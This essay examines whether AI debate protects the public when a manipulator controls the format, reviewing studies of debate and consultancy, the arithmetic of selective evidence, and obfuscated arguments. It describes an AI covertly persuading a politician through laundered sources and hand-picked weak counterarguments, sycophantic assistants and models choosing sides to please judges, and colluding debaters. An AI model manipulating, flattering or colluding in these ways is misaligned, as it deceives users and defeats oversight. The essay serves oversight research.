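# Why debate safeguards can fail when the manipulator controls the format

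## Debate, one-sided persuasion and the argument between them

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people can no longer check unaided, and researchers have worked on it since 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and can reply to each other. The judge, a person or a weaker AI model, knows less than either system and decides which answer is right. Members of the public, however, usually encounter a persuasive AI with no second system there to contradict it, and it is an open question whether debate can help them.

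In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims outside their expertise. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic aircraft, or whether that market had got no further than exploratory research. In the debate condition, judges picked an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. Each copy defended one of the two answers in three turns of at most 100 words, and from the second turn on it could attack what the other had written. The judges then picked again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single AI argue for one answer did not help.

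In the second scene, a voter at home asks a chat assistant about a local ballot measure. The assistant's operator has instructed it to persuade people to vote "no". It is polite and well informed, and every sentence it produces may be true. When the voter asks what the "yes" side thinks, the assistant answers that too. Nobody from the "yes" campaign is in the conversation or knows it is happening.

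### What the 2018 proposal was for

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe debate as a game. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning.

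"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali is warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point herself, but she only has to weigh the last one, once neither agent can add anything that would change her mind.

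All of this depends on a claim by Irving and his co-authors that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is so, an agent that lies will lose to a competent opponent, and training will push both agents towards honesty. Irving and his co-authors treat the claim as something to test, and it could hold for only some questions and judges.

The paper also gives a mathematical analogy, which shows exactly where the opponent comes in. Let H stand for the judge: a limited but error-free procedure that takes a question q, plus whatever statements the agents make, and returns yes or no. A single agent arguing for "yes" succeeds if some statement x gets the judge to agree:

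∃x H(q, x) = 1

Add an opponent, and the first agent succeeds only if it has a statement that survives every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In complexity theory, the first formula corresponds to the class NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each further round adds another quantifier, and a debate of many rounds corresponds to PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger and that includes perfect play in board games with a limited number of turns. So if the debaters are perfect, a weak judge can settle questions far beyond her own ability.

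The "∀y" represents the opponent. Without it, a single speaker searches for any statement that makes this particular listener say yes. This does no harm if the listener never makes errors, because only correct answers have such a statement. But human listeners make errors, and a capable enough speaker can search for a statement that triggers one.

Irving and colleagues call alignment "a training-time problem", and the debates in their proposal take place during training, not in front of the public. After training, the system can state its answer without running the rest of the debate, so the user sees an ordinary reply. If debate protects that user at all, it does so indirectly, by having made the model more honest before release. That protection is worth having, but it depends on the developer choosing to train this way, and on the user talking to that developer's model in a form that nobody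 has since instructed to promote a particular position. The people behind the voter's assistant can pick another model or give it other instructions.

In the original 2018 game, nobody assigns the sides, and both agents may give the same answer. Most later experiments instead assign one honest side and one dishonest side, so that the experimenters know which should win. Here, "debate" means the later version, in which two systems defend opposite answers.

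### One speaker instead of two

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tests what an opponent adds by comparing debate with a setup that has none, which it names consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues for a randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge sees both candidate answers, can question the consultant, and chooses when to stop. Michael's team doubled the consultant's word allowance so that the judge would read as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, in which a model learns to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from plausible ones, the model learns to sound truthful.

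The voter's chat only loosely resembles consultancy. A judge in a consultancy sees both possible answers and has to find out which is true, whereas the voter may not realise that anyone is trying to persuade him. On the other hand, he has friends, a search engine and perhaps weeks before the vote, while the judge has only the session. A result from consultancy could therefore understate or overstate the danger to him, and it isn't obvious which.

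The voter faces one-sided persuasion, an attempt to change someone's mind in which no opposing speaker can reply in front of that person. Format control makes this possible. It is the power to decide who speaks, in what order, at what length and speed, with which evidence, and whether anyone may reply.

Researchers also control the format in debate experiments, and they use that control to help the judge. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. The platform that Michael and colleagues built used highlighting to show the judge which quotations came word for word from the source text. It also held back each speech until both had arrived, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who they were. A manipulator, meaning anyone who controls the format and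 wants the listener to accept an answer whether or not it is true, has no reason to use that control to help the judge. The manipulator could be a campaign, a company, a state or, in more speculative cases, the AI system itself.

### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on debate to protect the public runs as follows.

1. Debate protects a judge through the replies of an honest and able opponent.
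2. A manipulator who controls the format leaves that opponent out or picks a poor one.
3. The people targeted have no adequate substitute of their own.
4. Outsiders cannot get a rebuttal to them where and when it counts.

Hence better debate does little for the people targeted.

In premise 1, an honest opponent is a speaker who argues for the true answer, can rebut the false one, and is not working with the manipulator. Irving and colleagues include most of these conditions in their own account. They say debate needs agents of roughly equal strength, since an agent that is too strong may tell lies the other cannot refute, and they warn that two agents with a shared reward could collude on a consistent falsehood.

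The substitutes in premise 3 are what a listener can bring to the conversation alone, such as suspicion of the speaker, background knowledge and a habit of looking things up. Premise 4 covers everyone else who might step in, including fact-checkers, rival campaigns and a second AI system. A correction from them doesn't count if it arrives after the vote or comes from a source the voter ignores.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish only that a manipulator won't host a fair debate in their own channel, which few people would have doubted. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which are strongly worded empirical claims. The lack of a reply hardly matters if listeners discount one-sided argument heavily enough, and controlling one conversation gives the manipulator little advantage if rebuttals reach most listeners in time. Realistic versions of both premises are matters of degree,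 so the conclusion is too.

The argument's strength also depends on who the manipulator is. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, separate misuse, where people use an AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the system causes harm that no user intended. The argument is strongest for misuse. Against misalignment, debate during training is supposed to prevent the developer from ending up with a manipulative model. The four premises then describe what happens if that training failed or was never tried.

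The argument is not an objection to using debate for its original purpose, which is training AI models. Premise 1 assumes that debate works when the opponent is good, and someone can accept all four premises and still want every AI developer to train its models through debate.

Not all one-sided persuasion counts as manipulation in this argument either. Jones and Bergen define persuasion as influencing people by appealing to their thinking or decision-making, in a way they could in principle resist. It can be rational, which means openly using reasons, evidence and sound argument, or manipulative, which means covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people decide. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. People who changed their minds for reasons can say what those reasons were and stand by them afterwards, while people who find out they were manipulated feel used.

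One speaker arguing one side can fall under either heading. The review cites experiments by Costello and colleagues in which conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because the model could answer even obscure variants of them. No opponent defended the conspiracy theories, and the lack of one does not seem to have harmed anyone.

Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation, and give the selective use of facts to support a case as an example. In the voter's chat, every sentence was true, and the persuasion came from the choice of which sentences to include. A rough test for such cases is to ask whether the listener would still have been convinced if an honest opponent had been free to answer. People talked out of a conspiracy theory probably would have been. We can't tell whether the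 voter would have been, because no opponent answered.

### Earlier versions of the worry

The premises come from different sources, and the writers who came closest to the whole argument were mostly discussing something broader than debate. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, opens with a remark by Wei Dai, who foresaw systems that would take any conclusion and any audience and return the most convincing arguments for that pairing. Kokotajlo expected slow progress, with defences also improving, and a significant but not massive deterioration in how societies form beliefs. He thought selective reporting was a bigger problem than fake news. He considered it possible, but not probable, that truth would rise to the top once every side had powerful argument-making software. He added that people could perhaps make this happen in some domains "by setting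 the rules of the debate". This raises the question of format control, but he did not ask who would set those rules.

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman and shifted the focus to assistants. She thought short encounters with an untrusted speaker were unlikely to change people much, but that months with a useful assistant might. She described a system that users come to trust on everyday questions, where they can check the answers, and then consult on questions where they can't. They let it filter what they read and become locked in to the product. In her middle scenario, the assistant gives users compelling arguments for what they already think and straw-man versions of the other side, because users reward it for that. In effect, users see their views tested against an opponent chosen to lose, even though nobody planned it. This complicates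 premise 2, which assumes a manipulator with an aim.

Barnes estimated that the persuasion problem was perhaps a tenth the size of the more standard ways alignment could fail. Her proposed defences include limits on building persuasive systems, bans or disclaimers for manipulative ones, filters that detect manipulative content, and certified truthful assistants, but not debate. She also expected a point of no return, after which those who control highly persuasive systems could co-opt any attempt to vouch for an AI's truthfulness.

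Rushing (2026) comes closest to making the full argument in a recent post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*. The post concerns systems much more capable than today's, which outperform people at every job that can be done remotely. Rushing imagines a busy politician whose AI wants him to believe that a longtime adviser is undermining him. Over a month, the claim reaches him through a think-tank report, emails from constituents and a remark by his chief of staff, most of which trace back to the same AI. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI shows him "the worst counterarguments available".

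Rushing then considers the obvious remedy, a second AI that exposes the first. He writes that the second system must be both motivated to expose the lie and in a position to do so, and he does not think either is clearly likely by default. The politician might trust one system far too much even if two did argue in front of him, or he might dismiss the episode as a glitch and carry on. Rushing calls debate "not a foolproof solution" but says it might help in some situations. Although he recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, he doubts whether anyone will have done so when it is needed.

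A commenter under the post objected that human technical advisers are often slanted too, exaggerating threats from their own field and bringing in their politics, and that democracies have survived them. The commenter thought the situation would become dangerous only once decision-makers could no longer follow the issues even with the help of advisers who disagree with one another. This is an objection to premises 3 and 4 as they apply to people in power, who tend to have opponents close at hand whether they like it or not, and more of them than an ordinary voter has.

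Rushing conceded in his reply that the AI might not need to be very good at persuasion. Most of the effect in his story comes from the trust the AI has earned by being useful, and from its role as the middleman that summarises documents and conversations for the person it advises. The commenter answered that this was a temptation to defer to competent systems, and that "persuasion" was the wrong word for it.

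## What an honest opponent adds to a listener's judgment

Under premise 1, a debate protects the judge through the replies of an honest and able opponent. But an opponent does several jobs, and a listener might be able to get some of them done in other ways. The opponent supplies missing evidence, meaning relevant facts that the first speaker left out. The opponent also refutes claims by showing that they are false or don't support the speaker's conclusion. Finally, the opponent lets the judge compare two accounts directly and ask which one fits the facts better.

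A debate about supersonic aircraft in Carro and colleagues' study shows what an honest opponent can add. The debater with the true answer reported that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that the United States had banned supersonic flights over its territory in 1973. A judge who believed that no supersonic airliner had ever flown was missing the first fact. Both facts also counted against the rival answer, that the United States lost interest because supersonic travel wasn't viable. The other debater argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist, which sounds like common sense by itself but much weaker to a judge who has just read about Concorde.

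If an honest opponent helps judges mainly by supplying missing evidence, a leaflet from the "yes" campaign could do much the same for the voter with the chat assistant at any time before the vote. But outsiders could refute the assistant's claims only if they knew what it had told him, and that conversation was private.

### Ten pieces of evidence

A small calculation shows how far selection can move someone without a single false statement. Suppose ten pieces of evidence bear on a claim. Each piece independently favours the claim with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, and the listener starts at 50%. A favourable piece is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 1.5. An unfavourable piece divides them by 1.5. After f favourable and u unfavourable pieces, the odds are

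odds = 1.5^(f − u)

and the probability is odds / (1 + odds).

Now suppose the claim is false, with four pieces of evidence for it and six against. A speaker who wants people to believe it shows three of the four. A naive listener treats these as a fair sample of all the evidence, so her odds rise to 1.5³ = 3.375, a probability of about 77%. If an opponent then presents all ten pieces, her odds become 1.5^(4 − 6), or roughly 0.44, and her probability falls to about 31%.

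The opponent can help without being that thorough. Answering three favourable pieces with three unfavourable ones returns the listener to 50%, cancelling the speaker's gain. Refutation alone does less in this example. If the opponent has no new evidence but can show that the speaker misread one of the three pieces, two remain, the odds are 2.25, and the listener is still at 69%. If all three pieces are genuine, as they are here, the opponent has nothing to refute. The voter is in the same position as this listener when every sentence the assistant produces is true.

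Direct comparison adds nothing in this calculation, because the listener gives each piece of evidence its exact weight whenever it arrives. Real people don't weigh evidence so exactly, which is one reason to run experiments. The example also favours the opponent. With these probabilities, about one false claim in six has six or more of the ten pieces in its favour, and for those claims full disclosure would push the listener further from the truth. However, a sceptical listener, who took into account that the speaker chose what to show, would never have gone as high as 77%.

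### Why lying might be harder than refuting

Irving and colleagues bet that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The reasoning is roughly that a liar has to keep each claim consistent with everything the judge can check and everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one failure that the judge can recognize. The judge also has less to do, because she can settle the disputed point without working out the whole question herself.

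*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a programming problem in which a critic helped the judge find an error. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to a requested number s. An AI model wrote a program that rejected requests as impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. A weaker AI model, acting as judge, read the program, retraced the sample cases and accepted it. A critic then stated the correct minimum and gave an example: with three points, the smallest possible sum is 5, so a sum of 3 is impossible. The judge worked through that example and changed its verdict. Nobody was lying here, but debate as a safeguard also relies on the judge being able to easily confirm a flaw it couldn't find itself.

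Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent can also help by staying quiet. In their human debates, debaters quoted less of the source text per round than consultants did. They guess that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent lets it stand, so a debater can rely on fewer quotations, while a consultant has to prove everything. If they are right, part of debate's protection comes from the opponent's ability to refute claims, even when there is no need to use it. The voter could then be misled by the lack of objections to his assistant's claims, which is not evidence for them because nobody was in a position to object.

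An honest opponent may miss the flaw in a false argument. Even if the opponent finds it, the argument may be so complicated that the judge can't follow the refutation, or she may already believe the lie and dismiss whatever contradicts it. How often these failures happen has varied a lot with the task and the judge.

### Early results, 2023 and 2024

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team, to act as both speakers and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the speakers could read. Judges saw only the arguments and the short passages the speakers chose to quote. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). The researchers estimated that judges could reach at most about 92.5% in practice, because some of the questions were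 ambiguous or flawed.

Judges in debates did better than judges in consultancies, despite seeing less of the story. The average debate revealed 3.5% of the text, and the average consultancy 5.8%. So the opponent helped by quoting the particular passage the other side would have preferred to leave out, rather than by simply adding more quotation. The researchers' review of the mistakes supports this. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge was free to ask for it, but had to know what to ask. Under the study's scoring rule, which rewards well-placed confidence and penalizes each extra round, the average judge in a human consultancy would have scored higher by answering "50-50" at the start and leaving.

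With GPT-4 in place of the human speakers, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 was a poor opponent that repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated how well it engaged with the other side at 1.6 out of 5, against 2.5 for people. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. When human consultants argued for the wrong answer, judges were right only 60% of the time. An opponent adds little when the speaker can't deceive anyone, and these results for GPT-4 in 2023 may not hold for today's models. The human comparison is also imperfect, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but only devised consultancy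 in June, so the two conditions drew on somewhat different people.

Two studies extended the comparison to AI speakers. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden stories and found that debate beat consultancy, with a larger advantage as the debaters became more skilled. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, where the judge could see everything the speakers could. On these tasks, the gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate didn't reliably beat letting the judge answer alone. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, caution that the AI judge in Khan's study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so a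 good part of the gap between debate and consultancy may reflect a judge that agreed with whichever consultant it heard.

Together, these results suggest that an honest opponent helps mainly by supplying evidence the judge lacks. Debate helped most when the judge couldn't see the source, and much less when she could.

### Taking the opponent apart

None of this separates the effect of hearing the other side from the effect of hearing the two sides answer each other. Arnesen and colleagues designed a test that does. They trained a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to argue about stories hidden from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had adjusted to stop it from simply agreeing with the speaker. They compared four formats on 433 questions.

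| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One speaker, arguing for one answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A speaker for each answer, in separate sittings, with the two scores averaged afterwards | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both speakers side by side, neither of whom has seen the other's argument | 75% |
| Debate | Both speakers side by side, each able to answer the other | 77% |

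The judge is nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy. Four of those points come from having someone argue for the other answer, even though the judge never compares the two cases directly. Another three come from reading both cases together. The last two may come from replies, or they may come from training, because the model in the debate condition had trained against an opponent and the model in the consultancy conditions had not. When the researchers cut debates to a single turn, so that neither side could reply, the judge was just as accurate.

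The refutations in these debates were poor, so the result doesn't show that refutation doesn't matter. In one transcript, about why a family was travelling through space, each debater accused the other of misinterpreting a character's words, in almost identical phrases, which gave the judge little help in deciding who was right. Arnesen and colleagues leave open whether the debaters failed to refute each other or the judge failed to use the refutations, and a more capable debater might give a different result.

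Their experiment also suggests that having an opponent changes how a speaker argues. During training, the debating model came to quote 96% more words from the story. The consultant came to quote 70% less, although that trend was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters that persuaded the trained judge also persuaded a different AI model. This relationship was much weaker for consultants, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the one judge they trained against. A manipulator whose system practises on listeners without an opponent would be training it in the same way as the consultant.

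Refutation plays a larger role in tests on code and logic puzzles. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge sees the whole problem and a proposed answer, so the speakers hold no hidden source text. A proposer defends its answer, and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree. This differs slightly from debate as defined here, because the critic may side with the proposer and nobody has to defend an answer they think is wrong. The measure is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge recognises correct answers and incorrect ones.

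In three of five pairings of a stronger speaker with a weaker judge, adding the critic raised the score by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points over consultancy. In the other two, the score changed by +1.4 and −0.2 points, neither distinguishable from zero. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7.3 when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it mostly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. In a preliminary test on the coding problems, running a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit there came from the critic examining the answer and not just from more argument.

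Elasky and colleagues trace the failures to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check what the critic points out. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but only 31% of those after debate. In another case they describe, a critic correctly noted that a program broke when its input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks, wrongly credited the program with a special rule for zero, and rejected the objection with high confidence. Because there were only five pairings, these conditions are little more than a plausible explanation.

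As in Arnesen's experiment, the later rounds made almost no difference. Verdicts with and without the rebuttals matched in 94% to 99% of cases on the three successful pairings. But the critic's opening message is already a refutation because the critic has read the answer, whereas in Arnesen's double consultancy neither speaker had seen anything from the other. The two findings are therefore fairly consistent, and together they suggest that one informed reply can help a listener a good deal but the exchange that follows adds little.

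It is unclear whether the reply has to be hostile. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with double consultancy and with a cooperative procedure in which two AI systems try to resolve their disagreement. Debate and the cooperative procedure, which are interactive, generally did better than double consultancy, which is static, though double consultancy did best for one pair of models on one set of hard multiple-choice questions. The cooperative procedure outperformed debate in 10 of 12 conditions. Its advantage was most consistent with weak judges, while debate did better with strong ones. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who hopes to protect the listeners least able to judge for themselves by showing them a debate.

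### People who already have an opinion

A fictional story is an easy case in one respect, because nobody has a prior view about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people do have views, COVID-19, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each session had three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o consultant, all with access to relevant sources, and the judges could ask questions. The team collected 448 sessions of each kind.

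Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, leaving a final gap of about ten points. Most of that gap came from people with mainstream beliefs, whose final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Each person judged many claims, so the result depends on 68 people rather than hundreds of independent judgments.

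The mainstream group lost accuracy under consultancy mainly because people abandoned correct answers, which happened in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions and 8.6% of their debate sessions. After consultancy, the judges' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Their Brier score, which measures the squared distance between confidence and outcome (lower is better), was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Reporting 50% every time would give a score of 0.25.

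Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar technologies to find people whose beliefs were weaker. Their 507 human judgments come from five experiments, two of which are compared here. Among the 92 people who read a debate about the question they were answering, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse, which raised accuracy to 57.6%. Among the 80 in consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. Yet the consultancy group's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 after debate.

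The debate group started ten points lower, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it had more room to improve. The final accuracies differ by about nine points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size. The study's significant result is the improvement within the debate group. People who began with the wrong general belief about a topic went from 20% to 44% on the specific question, a large improvement that still left them wrong more often than right.

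In a further experiment, people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate. Accuracy stayed at about 62%, while confidence rose by another five points. Talking with others who had read the same debate added no information, or at least none that people could use.

AI judges gave mixed results. With no prior belief in the instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% and three small open models got worse. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true or a false general belief, debate tended to strengthen that belief, but Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered somewhat from a false one. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less well when it has to overturn something the judge already believes. That would also explain much of the older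 record, and it would mean that premise 1 is weakest for people a manipulator has already convinced.

The same study contains a small piece of evidence against the bet. Carro and colleagues put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel to discuss a debate they had all read. A lone member with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone member with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels made up of different models. The researchers had created the disagreement through their instructions to the models, so these results may partly reflect how firmly the model followed a role rather than how persuasive the falsehood was.

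### Competing political messages

Most political persuasion concerns what people should want or which consideration should come first, and these questions have no established correct answer. Research on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out, is closer to the voter's situation. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, exposed adults and students to different mixtures of frames on two issues, the management of urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people encountered it. Competition between frames changed their influence but did not eliminate it.

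This supports premise 1, though in a weaker form. People who hear a competing frame aren't simply swayed by whoever speaks most. But the stronger frame still has an advantage, and a frame can be strong because it is appealing rather than accurate. In Carro's and Rahman's studies, an honest speaker at least had facts to point to. Someone arguing for the "yes" side of a ballot measure may have only different priorities to offer. An opponent can then make the voter's choice better informed, but no experiment could score whether that choice was right.

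### How much of the gain needs an opponent

Nearly all of the measured gain depends on somebody arguing for the other answer, but much less of it seems to depend on that person responding to the first speaker. In Arnesen's figures, seven of the nine points remained when the second speaker had never seen the first one's argument. In the coding tests, one critique helped as much as a longer debate. If this carries over to the public, outsiders wouldn't have to join a voter's chat and trade replies with the assistant. A good statement of the other side would give the voter most of the benefit, and a single reply to the assistant's argument might give him the rest.

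But both of those experiments used AI judges, and people may need the exchange more. In a third of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the judge ended the debate after one round or right after changing her mind, before either speaker could respond to her latest reasoning. The voter is likely to be less patient than a judge whose job is to find the right answer.

The headline gaps may also understate what a manipulator's listener loses. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. But consultants in the human studies argued for the false answer only about half the time, so the consultancy average mixes the harm from misleading consultants with the help from truthful ones.

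In Rahman and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from about 62% to 84% in the 218 sessions where the consultant argued for the truth, and fell from about 61% to 37% in the 230 where it argued for a falsehood. Debate led to accuracy ten points higher than consultancy on average, but about 14 points lower than with a truthful consultant and about 33 points higher than with a misleading one. The human consultancies in Michael's study show a similar gap. Judges were right 60% of the time when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 84% in debates.

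A manipulator chooses its side to suit its purpose, not at random, so how often it argues for something false depends on that purpose. For a campaign with a mostly accurate case, the average may be a fair guide, and an opponent could even make listeners somewhat less accurate by casting doubt on true claims. For a campaign that needs people to believe something untrue, the 33-point figure is more relevant. Even that figure comes from people who had both possible answers in front of them and had been asked to work out which was true.

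## When the opponent is weak, chosen by the manipulator or in league with it

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose both speakers and wanted the honest one to have a fair chance. A manipulator who has to allow an opponent can still make sure that the opponent is ineffective. The opponent may be less able than the manipulator's system and miss the flaws in that system's case. The manipulator may also supply a hand-picked opponent, chosen or written to lose. Or the two systems may collude, appearing to disagree while steering the listener towards the same conclusion.

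### An opponent who misses the flaw

In one of the unsuccessful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' coding tests, the critic was an inadequate opponent. The speakers were copies of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and the judge was the smaller gpt-oss-20B. A critic has to tell right programs from wrong ones, and this one did so slightly worse than a judge who had seen only the program, although the larger model solved 68% of the problems on its own and the smaller one 59%. Adding the critic made no measurable difference to the quality of the verdicts.

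In the pairings where debate worked, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. A listener in that position gets roughly the opponent's judgment, including its mistakes. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections to right ones. If the same holds outside coding and logic puzzles, a weak opponent will tend to concede points it should dispute. The voter with the chat assistant might then hear the "yes" side accept a false premise, which could leave him more confident than if he had heard nobody.

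An opponent also has to be willing to disagree with the listener. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four language models 145 moral and opinion questions and recorded the answer each model gave consistently. In debates before an AI judge, the models were more persuasive when arguing for that answer than against it. If a consistent answer counts as a belief, this mildly supports the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

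However, the researchers also let the models choose which side to defend, after describing a judge who probably disagreed with them. The models tended to choose the side the judge would like. So an AI system that can pick its position may not oppose a listener's false belief, and one assigned the true side may still not argue for it as well as it can.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

Even an opponent as capable as the manipulator can lose to an obfuscated argument, a false case so long or tangled that no honest debater can find the flaw in a reasonable amount of time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with prime numbers. Alice wants the judge to believe that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that such a number isn't prime, but they don't reveal its factors,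 and there is no known fast way to find them.

Suppose Alice divides the possible values of a number's smallest factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. Nine of her claims are true. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one must be false but can't tell which. If the rules make him pick one claim to challenge, he will probably pick a true one, and Alice can split that range into ten more. Bob loses even though he was right and Alice also knew that her argument had a flaw somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that obfuscation also emerged without prompting in earlier experiments by Barnes.

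They propose a different procedure, prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her case into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and together.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the steps repeat until what remains is simple enough for a person to judge.

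Alice gains points if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and she gains more if his error was larger. Bob loses the same number of points.

With the large number, Bob can say that exactly one range contains the factor and that all ten are equally likely. Each of Alice's claims then has a 90% chance of being true, while her conclusion, which needs all ten to be true, has almost no chance. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she repeats the trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about one percentage point, so she can't gain much from a flaw she can't locate.

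The protocol comes with two guarantees. Against a false case, an honest estimator can win on average with not much more computing effort than the prover used. An honest prover with a true case can also win, but only under two assumptions. One is provability, which means that the prover can correctly answer every subclaim her argument relies on. The other is stability, which means that small errors about the subclaims don't add up to a large error about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, a ρ-stable argument satisfies

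P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to reverse that majority, so ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are. By contrast, a chain of ten claims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, and longer chains have a higher ρ and are less stable. The protocol rejects a true conclusion if there is no stable argument for it. This is a drawback, but for a safety method, rejecting a true conclusion is better than accepting a false one.

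These mathematical results apply to well-trained systems, on average over many questions, and they assume the person's final judgment is correct. Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step, so each step can have only a few. The details are easy to get wrong. An earlier version of the main theorem was incorrect because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, an error that three of the authors later found and fixed.

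The protocol would be hard to use in front of the public. Bob wins because the scoring rule rewards him for saying, in effect, "one of these ten claims is false and I don't know which". An ordinary listener could easily take that answer for an evasion, and a manipulator has no reason to adopt a rule that rewards it.

### An opponent chosen to lose

The politician in Rushing's story asks his AI for the case in his adviser's favour, as a careful person should, but the AI gives him the worst counterarguments it can find. He has little reason to suspect them because the AI has been right before. He once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and his state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs. He may well conclude from the weak defence that no better one exists.

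A hand-picked opponent can therefore make the manipulator more persuasive than having no opponent would, because the listener believes she has heard both sides. The ten pieces of evidence from the previous section illustrate how large the effect could be. The claim is false, with four pieces for it and six against. A speaker who shows three favourable pieces raises a naive listener's confidence in the claim to 77%. A sceptical listener reasons that the speaker would show three favourable pieces whenever three existed, so she learns only that there are at least three. That is quite likely even if the claim is false, so her confidence ends at about 54%.

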